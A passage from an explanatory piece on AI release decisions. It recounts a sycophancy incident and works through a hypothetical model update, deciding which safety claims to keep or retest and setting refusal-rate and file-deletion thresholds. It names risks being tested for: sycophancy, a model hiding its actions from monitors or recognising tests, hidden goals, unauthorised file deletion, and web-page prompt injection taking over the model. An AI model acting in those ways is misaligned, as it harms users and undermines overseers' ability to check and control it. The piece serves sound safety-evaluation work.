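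A trigger based on effective compute would not have helped, because this was an update to the personality of an existing model. OpenAI had made several such updates over the previous year, but they provided little evidence about the risks of changing the training signal. OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from people's impressions and the measurements looked good.

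The experts' unease was weak evidence, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But a company can respond to a doubt by delaying a release briefly instead of cancelling it. Two days spent writing a test for sycophancy would probably have shown whether the experts were right to worry.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer sells an assistant called Heron 3 and wants to replace it with Heron 4 in eight weeks. Heron 4 has had some more training and is slightly better at most things. Two new tools let it run commands on a customer's computer and act on websites where the customer is logged in. The customers stay the same. Heron 2 was the last model to get a full assessment.

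The developer has a list of claims and dependencies from the earlier models. In quick tests, Heron 4 scores 42% in biology, compared with 41% for Heron 3, and solves 19 of 60 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 12. It appears to recognise 35% of safety tests, up from 20%.

| Claim | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot easily steal the model's weights | Keep | The same controls protect the new weights, and staff have confirmed that they are switched on |
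| The text filter recognises requests for help with weapons | Keep | It reads only customers' requests, and its version, settings and users are unchanged |
| The model cannot replace an expert in biological weapons | Partly retest | The scores barely differ, so experts check only whether Heron 3's known weaknesses remain |
| Staff would notice if the model misbehaved | Partly retest | The monitors are the same, but nobody has tested them on the new tools or on Heron 4's ability to hide its actions |
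| The model cannot build a working cyberattack | Redo | It solves more tasks and can now run its own code |
| The probe of the model's internal activity detects misuse | Redo | Training changed the activity that the probe reads |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Redo | The decline since Heron 2 exceeds the limit |
| Hidden instructions on web pages cannot take over the model | Redo | Heron 3 could read pages but not act on them, so an attack can now do far more harm |
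| The model will not delete files without permission | Redo | Heron 3 could not delete files, so it has no relevant record |

When testing refusals, the developer allows the rate of harmful answers to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points above that of a fixed reference model, Heron 2. On the same 20,000 requests, Heron 2 gave harmful answers to 1.0%, Heron 3 to 1.3% and Heron 4 to 1.6%. Heron 4 would have passed a paired comparison with Heron 3, but its rate is 0.6 points above Heron 2's. The developer therefore has to find out on which subjects the answers got worse and either correct the training or justify the higher rate.

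The biology decision is the easiest to challenge. Heron 4's new tools might let it use scientific software that Heron 3 could not. The experts should try the model with those tools, and if they find a clear gain, the decision would change to a full retest. The filter's test results, which are being kept, also don't measure how much harm Heron 4 could do if the filter missed a request.

Under the EU Code, the developer could argue that Heron 4 is similarly safe to Heron 3 for biological risk and skip outside testing for that risk, but it could not reasonably do so for cyberattacks. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to test most risks, which fits within the eight weeks if the outside evaluators start early.

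None of these tests can rule out hidden goals, and Heron 4 recognises more of them as tests. The developer therefore limits what the new tools can do. The model cannot access backups, and it needs a customer's approval before it spends money or sends a message.

The developer also decides to release Heron 4 in stages. Customers first get it without the new tools, so that the cause of any change in ordinary conversations is easier to identify. Staff use the tools for two weeks, and then a random sample of customers gets them for 100,000 tasks. Software checks every file before and after each task and keeps a copy of anything deleted.

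The developer wants to show that the model deletes files without permission in at most one task in 20,000. If it makes no unauthorised deletions in 100,000 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one in 33,000. One deletion raises the limit to about one in 21,000, which still supports the claim, but two raise it to about one in 16,000, which does not. The developer therefore tells its staff beforehand that a second unauthorised deletion will stop the trial. A model with a true rate of one in 20,000 would have only a 4% chance of passing. A model ten times safer would still have a 9% chance of failing, which the developer accepts.

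If the second deletion happens, the developer switches off the command tool and investigates, while customers keep using Heron 4 for conversation. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the fault, the count of 100,000 tasks would start again.
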